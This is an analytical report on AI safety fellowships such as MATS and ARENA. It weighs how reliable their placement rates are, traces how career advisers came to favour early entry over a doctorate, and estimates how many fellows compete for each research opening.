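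His figures on repeat fellowships are firmer because they rely less on judgment. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one after, so 13 did both. Among alumni of ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20.2 percent went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9 percent for MATS. Both percentages may be too low, because people tend to leave less prestigious programs off their profiles.

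Clay considered it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to a second program at a similar level. Undergraduates do several internships too, and a second fellowship may teach something new. But a person in a second fellowship has not yet found a lasting job, and will look like a success in any count based only on whether someone is working on AI safety.

MATS uses nearly the same number when it recruits. For its ninth cohort, MATS told applicants that 80 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked on AI safety or security and that 10 percent had co-founded start-ups in the field. By the following cohort, MATS had dropped the graduation cutoff and applied "about 80 percent" to alumni in general. MATS didn't explain in either advertisement how it counted. In 2024 it said it was looking up each alumnus separately because the survey was incomplete, so the figure may come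 from that work.

The 2025 survey is little help here because its table and text disagree. The table lists 83 to 100 percent of respondents in every cohort at an AI safety organization and 50 to 100 percent at a frontier lab, while the text puts the share at safety organizations at 50 to 80 percent or more. In the strangest row, for the 2024 extension cohort, all four respondents are listed at a frontier lab, whereas the follow-up in December 2024 had found one out of 18. Those four may have been hired since, the people with the best jobs may have been the ones who replied, or the column may be wrong. MATS warns that the survey skews heavily toward engaged and successful alumni and should be treated as an upper bound.

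ARENA asks participants about jobs on the last day of the course, so their answers mostly reflect intentions. In 2024, four of 33 participants had full-time AI safety roles by the end, and ARENA counted another 24 who were applying or planned to. At the end of the January 2026 course, four of 29 were in a hiring process, one as a direct result of the course. In June 2026, six of 26 had full-time jobs lined up, all from offers made before the course started, though the course may help them do those jobs better. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them because they had attended ARENA.

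AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment from Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, who disclosed that Arb's directors, including Yagudin, were alumni of the camp. They cautioned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so participants who seem to move into research through the camp may not have needed it to do so. The camp was the only one of the 17 programs Thomas-Walters audited to commission an external assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to her, suspected that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had little reason to do the same.

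The closest link between a program and a job is at Anthropic. More than 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic to work full time on AI safety, and the company says it has helped many more find safety work elsewhere. If nearly all of its 200 or so fellows have finished, that is about 70 hires. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reported that between 25 and 50 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts had received job offers. Anthropic can count the fellows it hires without a survey. It supervises each candidate for months before deciding, so its fellowship works partly as a long job trial, which MATS cannot offer.

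### How far to trust the placement rates

| Source | People | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey | 72 replies, 46% of alumni | Early to mid 2024 | 49% in alignment or control work; 29% researching independently |
| MATS extension follow-up | 18 replies from 36 fellows | December 2024 | 61% full time on safety; 17% without a job |
| Clay's profiles | 647 alumni and current fellows | No fixed interval | About 80% in AI safety |
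| MATS recruitment | Alumni from before 2025 | Not stated | 80% in AI safety or security |
| ARENA course survey | 26 of 26 who finished | Last day, June 2026 | 6 with jobs, all arranged beforehand |
| Anthropic | Past cohorts | Not stated | Over 35% hired by Anthropic for safety work |

Non-response alone could have skewed the 2024 figure substantially. If the 72 replies were a 46 percent response rate, there were about 157 alumni, and about 56 of those who replied said they were working on alignment in some form. The true rate would be 36 percent if none of the other alumni were doing so and 90 percent if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, and the similar figure from public profiles is some reassurance, although both sources are likely to miss people who have left the field.

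Counting independent research as success makes a bigger difference. Without the independent researchers, the 2024 rate falls from 78 percent to 49 percent. Both numbers are useful to Ruth, because the first measures how likely alumni are to be doing the work and the second how likely they are to be employed to do it. Some people choose independent research because they have their own ideas, and one respondent had about ten projects planned. Others do it while they look for a job, and MATS noticed several fellows doing this after the 2024 extension. One alumnus called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful.

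Other programs publish less. Thomas-Walters found that only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. LASR Labs says that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it makes this claim only in recruitment posts. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, says a quarter of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. It does not define such a role or say how many graduates it counted.

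### Who would have got there anyway

A high placement rate may mostly reflect whom a program selects. None of the 17 programs had published a comparison with people who did not take part. They admit a small fraction of applicants, chosen for ability and commitment, and such people would often do well without help. At ARENA's May 2026 course, eight of the 26 participants had already worked on AI safety or done research in it. Thomas-Walters gives particular weight to the 30 percent of MATS alumni who would have come unpaid, because such determined people are the most likely to have found a way into the field on their own.

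Asking alumni directly does not solve this problem. In the 2024 survey, 78 percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines mild doubt with strong belief. Only 10 percent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent said by one to six months. People find it hard to know what they would otherwise have done, and those who have just enjoyed several months of free housing and good company may overstate how much the program helped.

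Kidd objects that MATS's main purpose is to get people into the field sooner, and that many of them might have entered it eventually. He adds that anyone with a full-time offer from a good safety organization would presumably take it over a fellowship. That is a fair point about people's options when they apply, but it doesn't show whether they would have had an offer six months later. If MATS saves people a year, a survey that records only where they are now will miss that benefit, because it would also count people who entered late.

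A placement rate also doesn't capture the effect of founding an organization. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and Jesse Hoogland thinks MATS brought forward the research agenda at his organization, Timaeus, by more than a year. The rate counts each of them as one alumnus with a job, although Apollo has since hired other people, including ARENA alumni. These are self-reports too, but a founder is better placed than most to know whether his organization would have started without the people he met at MATS.

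A fellow may take a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled, which benefits the fellow without benefiting the field. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

To measure what a program does for its fellows, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the people who just got in with those who just missed. Selection is noisy enough to make this reasonable. In one case she cites, a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average barely moved, but individual ratings shifted a good deal (the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 on a ten-point scale), and the two who did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average". Two applicants just either side of the cutoff are probably about equally good, so if their careers later diverge, the program is a likely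 reason.

In the summer of 2026, MATS put 63 people on its waiting list. Suppose that after eighteen months 55 percent of them were working full time on AI safety, compared with 75 percent of the 63 people who had only just received offers. (Both percentages are invented.) MATS could then claim to have raised the chances of borderline applicants by 20 percentage points. It could not claim the other 55, because people like them got there without it. With groups this small the answer would be rough. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

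1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 63 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 63) ≈ 0.16

so the real gain could be anywhere from about 4 to 36 points. Five cohorts of the same size would bring the margin down to about 7 points.

A more refined version, called regression discontinuity, plots outcomes against applicants' scores and looks for a jump at the cutoff. This accounts for higher-scoring applicants tending to do better anyway. Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programs to get enough applicants near the cutoff. MATS is also harder to study this way because mentors make the final choice and each stream has its own cutoff. A study there would have to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the next on that mentor's list.

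Some people on the waiting list may also have got in later. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers*, about 26 percent of applicants for the summer 2026 cohort had applied before, so someone who narrowly misses out in one round can easily be a fellow in the next. Others will join a different fellowship. The comparison would then measure what a person gains from getting into MATS now rather than taking their next best option, which may be another program. That is close to what Ruth wants to know when she decides how hard to try for MATS, but the comparison would understate what fellowships as a whole do for people who would otherwise have had none.

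A participant in the same discussion who had worked for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, raised a different objection, that a comparison at the cutoff leaves out the strongest people. They argued that a course with fifteen places exists mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined. When another commenter made a similar point about a few people having most of the impact, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a job without a fellowship. That seems right about jobs but is less convincing about organizations like Apollo, which might never have existed without a fellowship.

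Kidd was most reluctant about another commenter's proposal to choose one cohort partly at random. He argued that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and he did not want to risk a weaker cohort when AI might match human abilities within a few years. He also pointed out that the most important results take six to eighteen months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they mostly don't apply to looking up people whom MATS accepted or turned down two or three years ago, which would delay nobody and would not require a mentor to take anyone. Programs would need the applicants' consent or another proper legal basis for using their data.

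Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own assessment, which included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. That assessment also had no comparison group, but ML4Good plans to include one for its next cohort.

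## How advisers came to recommend early entry

Advisers changed what they told newcomers in 2022 and 2023. The surveys and profiles of alumni, including the MATS survey, all date from 2024 or later, so they cannot have influenced that change. Advisers may have been responding to the programs' existence, or to something else that changed in the same years.

### The doctorate becomes optional

In its older review of technical safety careers, 80,000 Hours told readers that the first step "is usually to pursue a PhD in machine learning at a good school". The aim was to get a post at a top research center and eventually to oversee safety research. 80,000 Hours thought academic centers and DeepMind, which had many of the best posts, would probably require the degree for research roles. It also thought a doctorate would leave graduates good alternatives, such as AI policy, if safety research didn't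 suit them. Engineers could take a master's degree or train in industry instead. Yet none of the three people it profiled as examples, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Ziegler and Chris Olah, had finished a doctorate, and Olah had no degree at all.

80,000 Hours was still giving this advice after June 2022, since the same review recommended a guide published that month, Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. Rogers-Smith copied parts of the guide, with credit, from researchers in the field. One of them, Rohin Shah, distinguished research leads, who choose and direct projects, from research contributors, who carry them out. Most leads had doctorates. Shah could name ten people without one who were doing a lead's work and clearly deserved funding, but he thought several of them might do much better work in five years if they got one.

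For contributors, Rogers-Smith quoted what two employers were asking for, and neither asked for a degree. DeepMind would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A member of Redwood's staff thought that anyone able to program a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, should already be talking to Redwood.

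Rogers-Smith still called a doctorate the default for aspiring leads. His main advice for the first few years was to go wherever one would improve fastest, whether or not that was a safety organization, because most good mentors worked outside the field. But he worried that people who spent a couple of years building skills elsewhere would never move into safety, since people easily persuade themselves that their current work is helping. He thought jobs at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI or Redwood were safe choices. If Ruth worked anywhere else, she would have to judge how likely she was to leave when the time came.

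Richard Ngo, who had made the case for preparing elsewhere in 2019, changed his emphasis too. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he told newcomers, "You can get started quickly", because deep learning is a much shallower subject than physics or mathematics. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.) He wrote that first-year university mathematics is enough to begin research, and that coding ability matters more. For governance, he thought someone with no background could advance knowledge of a narrow topic within six months.

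Ngo still thought that most of the best mentors worked outside alignment and that inexperienced researchers should prioritize finding the best mentor possible, perhaps in a professor's lab. But he now added that, because doctorates take so long and AGI might come soon, students should make sure their supervisor would be excited to supervise some research relevant to alignment.

In its new review, published in July 2023, 80,000 Hours warned that safety research roles "can be very hard to get" and that most people would need some career capital first. It added that readers "may not need to spend a long time building this career capital", because it had seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year. Others might need several years. It told strong software engineers they could apply for some posts right away, even with no background in machine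 learning, and still said so in 2026 in *AI safety technical research*.

80,000 Hours now wrote that some research roles would require a doctorate "but many won't". It still considered a doctorate "practically the default" for research leads, but thought contributors could often learn more as software or machine-learning engineers than in a doctorate. It recommended learning software engineering at a big technology company or a promising start-up, and machine learning at a leading AI company, but warned that some of the work at leading AI companies might speed up dangerous capabilities.

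The advice changed less in substance than in wording. In both reviews, engineers did not need a doctorate, and 80,000 Hours still expected most future leads to get one. The main change was in how it treated engineering. In the older review, engineering was a good alternative for people who did not want to be research scientists. By 2023 it was an ordinary way in, and an engineer might later lead projects. That matters a good deal to Ruth, who programs well and has no publications. 80,000 Hours had shortened the preparation it expected, but many readers would still have to prepare elsewhere first, for example by working at a big technology company for a few years.

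### "Try this path for a few months"

The strongest call for early entry in these years came from an EA Forum post, *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022). It argued that the largest share of young people in effective altruism (originally "most" of them) should try technical safety research for at least a few months. tlevin reasoned that people cannot know whether they would be very good at something until they try it, and that careers differ so much in impact that it makes sense to start with the most valuable one and work down the list. tlevin considered technical safety research the most valuable because few people were doing it and other work on AI would achieve little unless somebody solved the technical problem.

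tlevin did not discuss whether to get a doctorate. Trying the path meant taking a course in AI, joining an introductory alignment course run from Cambridge, or writing clear summaries of existing research. An appendix by another forum member suggested starting with six hours on a published open problem, and reconsidering if those were among the worst six hours of the week. General software engineering appeared only as another possible first step. The commitment was small enough that someone could try the path and still begin a doctorate or an industry job afterwards.

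In May 2023 tlevin added a note withdrawing the conclusion. tlevin now thought that most people early in their careers should work on AI governance, unless they had outstanding talent for alignment research or a very strong fit with something else. Policy had come to look more tractable and alignment research less so. tlevin still stood by much of the reasoning and did not suggest that people should spend longer preparing.

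In one reply, Locke_USA, a commenter with more than three years in AI policy, thought that spending three months teaching oneself alignment would do little for a policy career. It might even hurt, because it could leave a strange gap on a resume or a link to an odd-looking organization. Locke_USA thought a technical job at a mainstream employer might help more. For someone undecided between research and government, those months could therefore be an easy way to test research but slightly hurt their prospects in government. tlevin found the criticism persuasive enough to strike out several claims about policy.

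### Lawsen's case against rushing

The usual argument for entering at once rests on timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI systems will match or exceed people at most work. If that happens in five years, a newcomer who starts a six-year doctorate will finish too late. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, who managed 80,000 Hours' career advisers, wrote that people were drawing this conclusion too quickly. He was giving his own opinion, but guessed that his colleagues mostly shared it.

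Lawsen began with a common misreading of forecasts. In March 2023 users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave July 2027 as their median date for AGI. A median is only the date by which they thought the chance was 50 percent, and they gave AGI just a 7 percent chance of arriving during 2027 itself. They put the chance that it would come after January 2029, about six years away, at 41 percent. They also thought there was a 9 percent chance that some existing system already met the site's definition. Leaving out that 9 percent, and assuming that all work after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay would leave a career with

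0.41 / 0.91 ≈ 0.45

of its original value. The delay would pay off if it made the person a bit more than twice as useful (1 / 0.45 ≈ 2.2).

Lawsen thought even this was too harsh on doctorates. Such forecasts are unreliable, so people should spread their estimates over more years than the Metaculus curve did, which makes planning around any one date less sensible. Doctoral students also do research. Lawsen compared a doctorate to an entry-level research job and pointed to Collin Burns, who had produced a notable paper in only his second year. People who skip the doctorate also spend their first couple of years learning the basics. Lawsen concluded that Ruth should think much more about whether a particular doctorate suited her than about when AGI would arrive.

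He conceded some points to the other side. A more spread-out forecast also makes very early dates more likely. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from systems like today's largest ones, which are harder to study at a university. A doctoral student may not be free to work on alignment. He also thought it was a plain mistake to start a doctorate before checking whether one could go straight into the work.

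Tristan Cook replied that Lawsen had not shown what his title claimed. Cook argued that most estimates of the time to AGI had shortened over the previous few years, so fewer people should probably do doctorates than before. Personal fit could still decide who should do one, but the bar should be higher. Lawsen doubted that it made sense to decide first how many people should take each path and then fill the places.

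Benjamin Todd, the cofounder of 80,000 Hours, raised a more damaging objection. The 45 percent figure is based on the assumption that a year of work is equally valuable whenever someone does it before AGI, but Todd thought early work was worth more. The safety community was probably growing by over 40 percent a year, so a year spent building it now would have a much larger effect, perhaps three to ten times that of a year spent building it a decade later. Research also has steps that must follow one another, so a hundred people working for one year will not get as far as ten people working for ten. Finally, he thought people could do more good if AGI came soon, so they should plan as if it were somewhat closer than they believed. Someone who gave equal odds to short, medium and long timelines might want about 70 percent of the community's effort to go toward the short ones.

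Lawsen answered that other things he had left out supported the opposite conclusion. He argued that people working just before AGI will know much better what it looks like, and that a doctorate takes up the most junior years of a career rather than the best ones. An experienced researcher may also become more valuable as more junior people who need direction enter the field. Todd agreed that work could become more valuable later and that he should have mentioned it. They still disagreed about the size of these effects, which neither had measured.

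Todd had already estimated the effect of delay in a reply to tlevin, who had estimated that waiting a year to start a policy career would reduce its impact by 10 to 20 percent. Todd thought this was too high because it assumed AI would arrive in exactly twenty years. He preferred to assume that AI had the same chance of arriving each year, which is about 3.5 percent if the chance within twenty years is 50 percent. With a 5 percent annual chance, and productivity growing by 30 percent a year until it reached 100 times its starting level, he found that a year's delay reduced lifetime impact by 6.6 percent. A year of preparation would then be worth taking if it made someone about 7 percent more productive permanently.

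If Ruth lost the same share in each of five years, she would need to be about 41 percent more useful afterward to make up for it, since 1 / 0.934⁵ ≈ 1.41. At a discount rate of 20 percent, she would need to be two and a half times as useful. A good doctorate could plausibly provide the 41 percent gain, while five years in an unrelated job might not. But Todd's figure depends on productivity rising for almost eighteen years of a career, and it leaves out the advantages of early work that he later emphasized to Lawsen.

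Lawsen made the argument again in *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make*, an 80,000 Hours podcast released in September 2023, after he had left for Open Philanthropy. He told the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that the year when AGI is most likely to arrive might not be the year when a given person can help most. Someone who needs five years to become useful can't do much about AGI that arrives in three, so they should plan for the cases in which it takes longer. He also believed that most useful alignment work would happen shortly before AGI, though he admitted this was controversial. If so, and if AGI were ten years away, it could make sense to spend seven or eight years preparing and two or three working on the problem.

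Lawsen still told people to accept an internship or job as a research engineer with an alignment team they thought was good, because doing the work is one of the best ways to learn it. He worried about people who could not get such an offer and tried to contribute anyway. New graduates who did research alone would get little feedback and might have nothing an employer could recognize. Some of them had turned down a good engineering internship or doctorate to do it. Others took organizing jobs they disliked when they could have been testing themselves as researchers.

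A mentored fellowship removes much of what worried him about doing research alone, so his advice would not obviously stop Ruth from accepting a place at MATS. If MATS rejected her, his advice would count against spending a year studying on her own if she could join a strong engineering team instead.

### What moved the advice

The new programs and the new advice appeared at about the same time, but there is little evidence in the advice that the programs caused the change. Advisers mostly gave other reasons why newcomers could start soon.

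| Advice | Why newcomers could start soon | How programs come in |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' older review, still current after June 2022 | Engineers need no doctorate, and Ziegler prepared in six weeks | Refers readers to Rogers-Smith's guide |
| Rogers-Smith, June 2022 | Employers test skills and often ignore degrees | Company residencies can replace a doctorate; MATS and Redwood's bootcamp are next steps |
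| tlevin, June 2022 | Few people do the work, and only trying it reveals talent | An introductory course is one way to try |
| Ngo, 2023 | Deep learning needs little background | Bootcamps teach research skills; policy fellowships speed up entry to government |
| 80,000 Hours, July 2023 | Talented people had moved over in under a year | MATS is an option for newcomers |

Most of these advisers presented programs simply as a next step. Ngo put Redwood's bootcamp and ARENA first on his list of ways to learn empirical research, but his reason for thinking people could start quickly was that the subject was shallow. 80,000 Hours mentioned MATS as a program newcomers could apply to, but didn't connect it to the people who had moved into the field in less than a year.

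Three passages come closer to citing a program as a reason to enter the field early. Rogers-Smith wrote that a residency could let someone become a research lead without a doctorate, but he meant residencies at the big AI companies, which Olsson had already recommended in 2018. He also thought that working closely with a strong mentor was probably better than a doctorate for conceptual research, which relies more on argument than on experiments, and he described MATS as a structured way to learn how such a mentor thinks. Ngo called short master's degrees and policy fellowships quick routes to mid-career government roles. These passages show that some advisers thought a program could save years, but not that they would have recommended a slower route without the programs.

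The programs were also small at the time. When Rogers-Smith published his guide, MATS had completed only its first trial and had closed applications for its second cohort. Its early cohorts concentrated on theory, yet the advice changed most for engineers and people who run experiments. In July 2023, 80,000 Hours still described theoretical jobs as scarce and doctorates as fairly common among the people who held them. If mentored fellowships had driven the change, advice for theorists should have changed first. This comparison is rough, because bootcamps already served engineers and MATS had broadened somewhat by 2023, but it counts against fellowships being the main cause.

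The evidence suggests that changes among employers influenced this advice more than fellowships did. Olsson's list of openings in 2018 covered six organizations. By June 2022 Rogers-Smith could add Anthropic, Redwood, the Alignment Research Center and a new company called Conjecture, and he quoted hiring tests that a good programmer might pass without a doctorate. He also noted that the distinction between researchers and engineers was disappearing at Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because they cared less about the prestige of a doctorate and partly because their research relied more on building large systems. Advisers could conclude from these changes alone that more people could apply directly.

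More employers did not necessarily mean many more jobs. Rogers-Smith himself warned that there were not many jobs in alignment. Estimates of the field's size were too uncertain to show how fast it was hiring. tlevin put full-time technical researchers at 100 to 200, and a commenter called that a serious undercount, citing his own two-year-old tally of 300. tlevin objected that the tally included 34 people from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose AI safety research group had four members. A year later, 80,000 Hours estimated about 300, with a 90 percent range of 76 to 536.

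The effect of funding is harder to separate from that of the programs because grants, such as Open Philanthropy's to MATS, paid for them. Funding also let people enter the field without a program. Rogers-Smith urged readers to ask the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for months of self-study, tutoring or independent research, and reported that an application took only an hour or two. But funders supported doctorates too, and 80,000 Hours was already describing funding as plentiful when it still called a doctorate the usual first step. The advice also kept moving toward early entry after the FTX Future Fund lost its backer in November 2022. Plentiful funding probably made direct entry easier to recommend, but it probably wasn't what changed advisers' minds.

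Shorter timelines explain less of the advice given in 2022 and 2023 than one might expect. tlevin was urging people to try research while assuming that AI was roughly twenty years away. Rogers-Smith thought a doctorate looked like a poor choice if AGI was five years off and much less of a problem if it was fifteen, but he did not say which he believed. By 2023 timelines were clearly affecting Ngo's advice about doctorates. 80,000 Hours, however, considered the argument that short timelines count against a doctorate in its new review and largely rejected it. It thought AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s, but advised readers to give more weight to how well a doctorate suited them than to timelines, for much the same reasons as Lawsen. It told newcomers not to worry much about delay, while also telling them that they might need less than a year of preparation.

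Advisers may not have written down everything that influenced them. Watching a few people go through MATS, for example, might have made an adviser more optimistic about newcomers. Some advisers were also involved in programs themselves, as Ngo was when he mentored at MATS in the winter before he published his 2023 advice. The clearest trace of a program in the advice is a small edit to Rogers-Smith's guide. The original sent readers who were new to the arguments about AI risk to essays by Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Ngo, while the updated version that BlueDot Impact distributes sends them to BlueDot's own alignment course. The edit is evidence that a program changed where advisers sent people, but it doesn't show that the program changed how soon they told people to start.

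AI timelines later became a more prominent reason to recommend early entry. In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on advanced AI. That decision came too late to explain its 2023 review, but could help explain its later advice. In a 2026 interview about his new book, Todd told Zershaaneh Qureshi that companies might automate AI research within a few years and that this dramatically changed what people should do with their careers.

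## How many fellows there are for each opening

Ruth could follow the advice to start early, finish a good fellowship and then find few jobs to apply for. People in the field were already complaining about this in early 2023, while MATS was running its third cohort. The complaint appears under *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see*, a list of ideas that came out of a two-week retreat in December 2022. (One reply mentions about two hard months for funding after FTX failed, which dates the exchange fairly closely.)

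One person who had worked for a year and a half at FAR AI, a safety research organization, complained that newcomers had plenty of ways to train for a few months, including MATS and Redwood's bootcamp, but that the big employers could take only a few people a year. Many newcomers had done some programs and were now "kind of stuck as junior researchers". The usual way to stay in the field was independent research on a grant. That was risky, because two years of it with little output looks bad on a resume, while even a mediocre doctorate leaves a person with a title. Another participant had spent nine months building skills and nearly got a job at a London research organization.

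One more optimistic reply argued that competition for places was not necessarily bad, that grants for independent alignment research were still fairly easy to get, and that the best junior researchers would be ready to lead teams within a year or two. If so, they would soon create jobs for others. Nobody in the discussion had counted the junior researchers or the jobs, and enough figures for a rough count did not appear until 2025 and 2026.

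### Fellows finishing in 2026

The usual figure for the supply of fellows comes from Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what she could find about hiring in the field that spring. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. She also guesses that the number finishing 15 to 20 governance fellowships each year is in the "mid-hundreds." She gives no source for the technical figure, and her own research on the fellowships was still unpublished when she wrote. She says she had been around AI safety for only four months, though Ryan Kidd of MATS and others gave her feedback.

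The programs whose size is known fall well short of 2,000 fellows. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts a cohort at about 120 fellows, so three cohorts a year would make about 360. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Pivotal had 38 places in 2025, up from 15 the year before, according to a comment under *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*. Even if all of Anthropic's fellows had finished in a single year, these three programs would total about 600. To reach Zurek's figure, Astra, ERA, LASR and many smaller programs would together need another 1,400 to 1,900 fellows.

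Christopher Clay's data raise the same doubt. The 647 profiles in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* cover perhaps a third to a half of the people who had ever taken part in nine major fellowships, which implies 1,300 to 1,900 people over all their years. Zurek expects more than that in one year. The programs have grown quickly, but part-time programs probably also make up a good share of her total. One reader of *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* objected to grouping SPAR and AI Safety Camp, which are part time and unpaid, with a full-time paid fellowship like ERA. The distinction matters a lot when counting job seekers, since someone who did a project in the evenings may already have a job or be halfway through a degree.

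Full-time fellows don't all look for work straight away either. About 75 percent of MATS fellows stay on for an extension, so perhaps 90 of the 120 who started in summer 2026 will start looking in 2027. Others go back to a doctorate. At least 11 percent of the people in Clay's data went on to another fellowship, so adding up cohorts counts them twice.

Zurek's figure of 2,000 to 2,500 is therefore better read as the number of fellowship places completed than as the number of people who then apply for jobs. Nobody has published the number who apply, but it could easily be half of Zurek's figure.

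### New posts from growth

Demand is a matter of absorption capacity, the number of new people that employers can hire, supervise and pay in a given period. One way to estimate it is to take the size of the field and multiply by its growth rate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) makes this possible. Its author listed every AI safety organization he could find, looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and guessed how many full-time staff each one had. He counted about 600 people in technical work and 500 in everything else, mainly policy, governance and advocacy. From the founding dates of the organizations, he estimated that technical staff were growing by 21 percent a year and the others by about 30 percent. Over the next year this would produce

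604 × 0.21 + 500 × 0.30 ≈ 127 + 150 = 277

new posts. If the whole field grew at the lower rate the answer would be about 230, and at the higher rate 330.

The growth rates are less reliable than they look, because the model assigns each organization its 2025 size in every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is listed with 30 technical safety staff in both 2010, the year it was founded, and 2025. The modeled growth therefore comes only from new organizations and leaves out hiring at existing ones, such as the 30 jobs added when a team grows from 10 people to 40.

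The list also shows that new organizations had added few jobs lately. Technical organizations founded in 2023 had 136 staff by 2025, 50 of them at the British government's AI Security Institute. Those founded in 2024 had 83, and those founded in the first nine months of 2025 had 24. Young organizations are small and may grow, so the decline partly reflects their age. But the estimate of 127 new technical posts a year depends on a curve that keeps rising. A reader of the EA Forum copy of the analysis thought the curve was starting to flatten, and the author replied that the year wasn't over.

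The same list offers some support for the optimist of early 2023. About 40 percent of the technical staff in 2025 worked at organizations that had not existed at the start of 2023, including Apollo Research, which came out of MATS. New leaders did create jobs, but far more slowly than the programs added places.

The count of staff is probably too low. An academic in technical safety pointed out on the EA Forum that a lot of safety work goes on in universities and companies that don't use the label. Another reader noticed on LessWrong that the author's revisions always raised his earlier numbers, and suggested that the current total might be short by 50 to 100 percent. Anthropic's figure of 40 technical safety staff in 2025 certainly looks low now, because the company has hired about 70 of its own fellows for safety work since early that year. The list also has errors in the other direction.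 It includes 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where one employee thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to the risks from very advanced AI. If the field were twice as large and growing at the same rates, it would add about 550 jobs a year.

The sum above covers only net growth, so it leaves out the jobs that open when people leave. A departure makes room for a newcomer only if the person leaves the field, because a researcher who moves from METR to Anthropic fills one opening and creates another. If one person in ten left the field each year (an invented rate), a field of 1,100 would have 110 more openings a year, and a field of 2,200 would have 220.

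*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a survey of the whole field that may give a better headcount. MATS commissioned it in spring 2026 and was expected to publish it later in the year. The contractor found it easy to count people twice. One man was listed in senior positions at four organizations because he had funded many groups and some had given him leadership or advisory roles. The contractor also expected a "flood of 2026 funding" just after the survey. If that money arrived and employers spent it on staff, the field may have grown much faster in 2026 than in 2025, and neither count would show it.

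### Job advertisements

The other way to estimate demand is to count advertisements. Between March 13, 2023 and March 9, 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, from 540 organizations. That is about 1,220 a year, more than four times the estimate based on growth.

Part of the gap is real hiring that the first method misses, such as replacements and new posts at existing organizations, and part comes from a broader definition of an AI safety job. The AI companies, for instance, placed 645 of the postings and sought information security skills in nearly half of them. An engineer who protects a company's servers would not appear in a count of safety researchers.

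The number of postings is also only a rough guide to the number of jobs, and nobody knows whether it is too high or too low. An employer may advertise the same post twice, and the total includes a few general invitations to express interest and possibly some volunteer positions. But one advertisement can lead to several hires, and employers fill plenty of jobs privately without listing them on the board.

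Ruth needs to know how many of the postings were open to newcomers, but the published breakdown of the 3,654 covers only skills, types of employer and leadership titles. It doesn't separate fellowships from permanent jobs, so some postings may advertise the same programs whose alumni are looking for work. It also doesn't sort postings by the experience they required. Going by job titles, at least 349 postings, or just under 10 percent, were for leadership posts such as directors and heads of department. Many others will have required years of experience without having a leadership title.

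The breakdown by skill is closer to what she needs. The board tagged 1,571 postings, 43 percent of the total, as needing research skills, or about 524 a year. These are the closest match for people leaving a technical research fellowship, though 414 of them also needed policy skills, and many of those would suit a governance fellow better.

### Two to twenty fellows for each opening

Dividing Zurek's 2,000 to 2,500 technical fellows by each measure of demand gives very different answers.

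| Measure of demand | Openings a year | Technical fellows per opening |
|---|---|---|
| New technical posts from growth | 127 | 16–20 |
| New posts of every kind from growth | 277 | 7–9 |
| Postings that ask for research | 524 | 4–5 |
| All postings | 1,220 | About 2 |

The first row is too pessimistic because it ignores replacement hires and growth inside organizations. The last is too optimistic because it assumes that a research fellow could take any job in the field, including legal jobs. If only half of the fellows are looking for work, the ratio for research postings falls to about two. A fair range is roughly two to twenty technical fellows for each suitable opening, and the true figure is more likely in the lower half.

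The claim that fellows outnumber openings still holds, at least for research. There would be enough research postings only if no more than about one fellow in four or five were looking for a job, which seems too low even with many part-time participants in the total. If employers filled as many research posts privately as they advertised, there would be enough openings even if half of the fellows were looking, which is closer to plausible. Both figures assume that employers hire only fellows, but fellows compete with people who have doctorates or years of industry experience.

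If half the fellows are looking for work and could do any of the jobs, there are about as many postings, counting jobs of every kind, as fellows looking.

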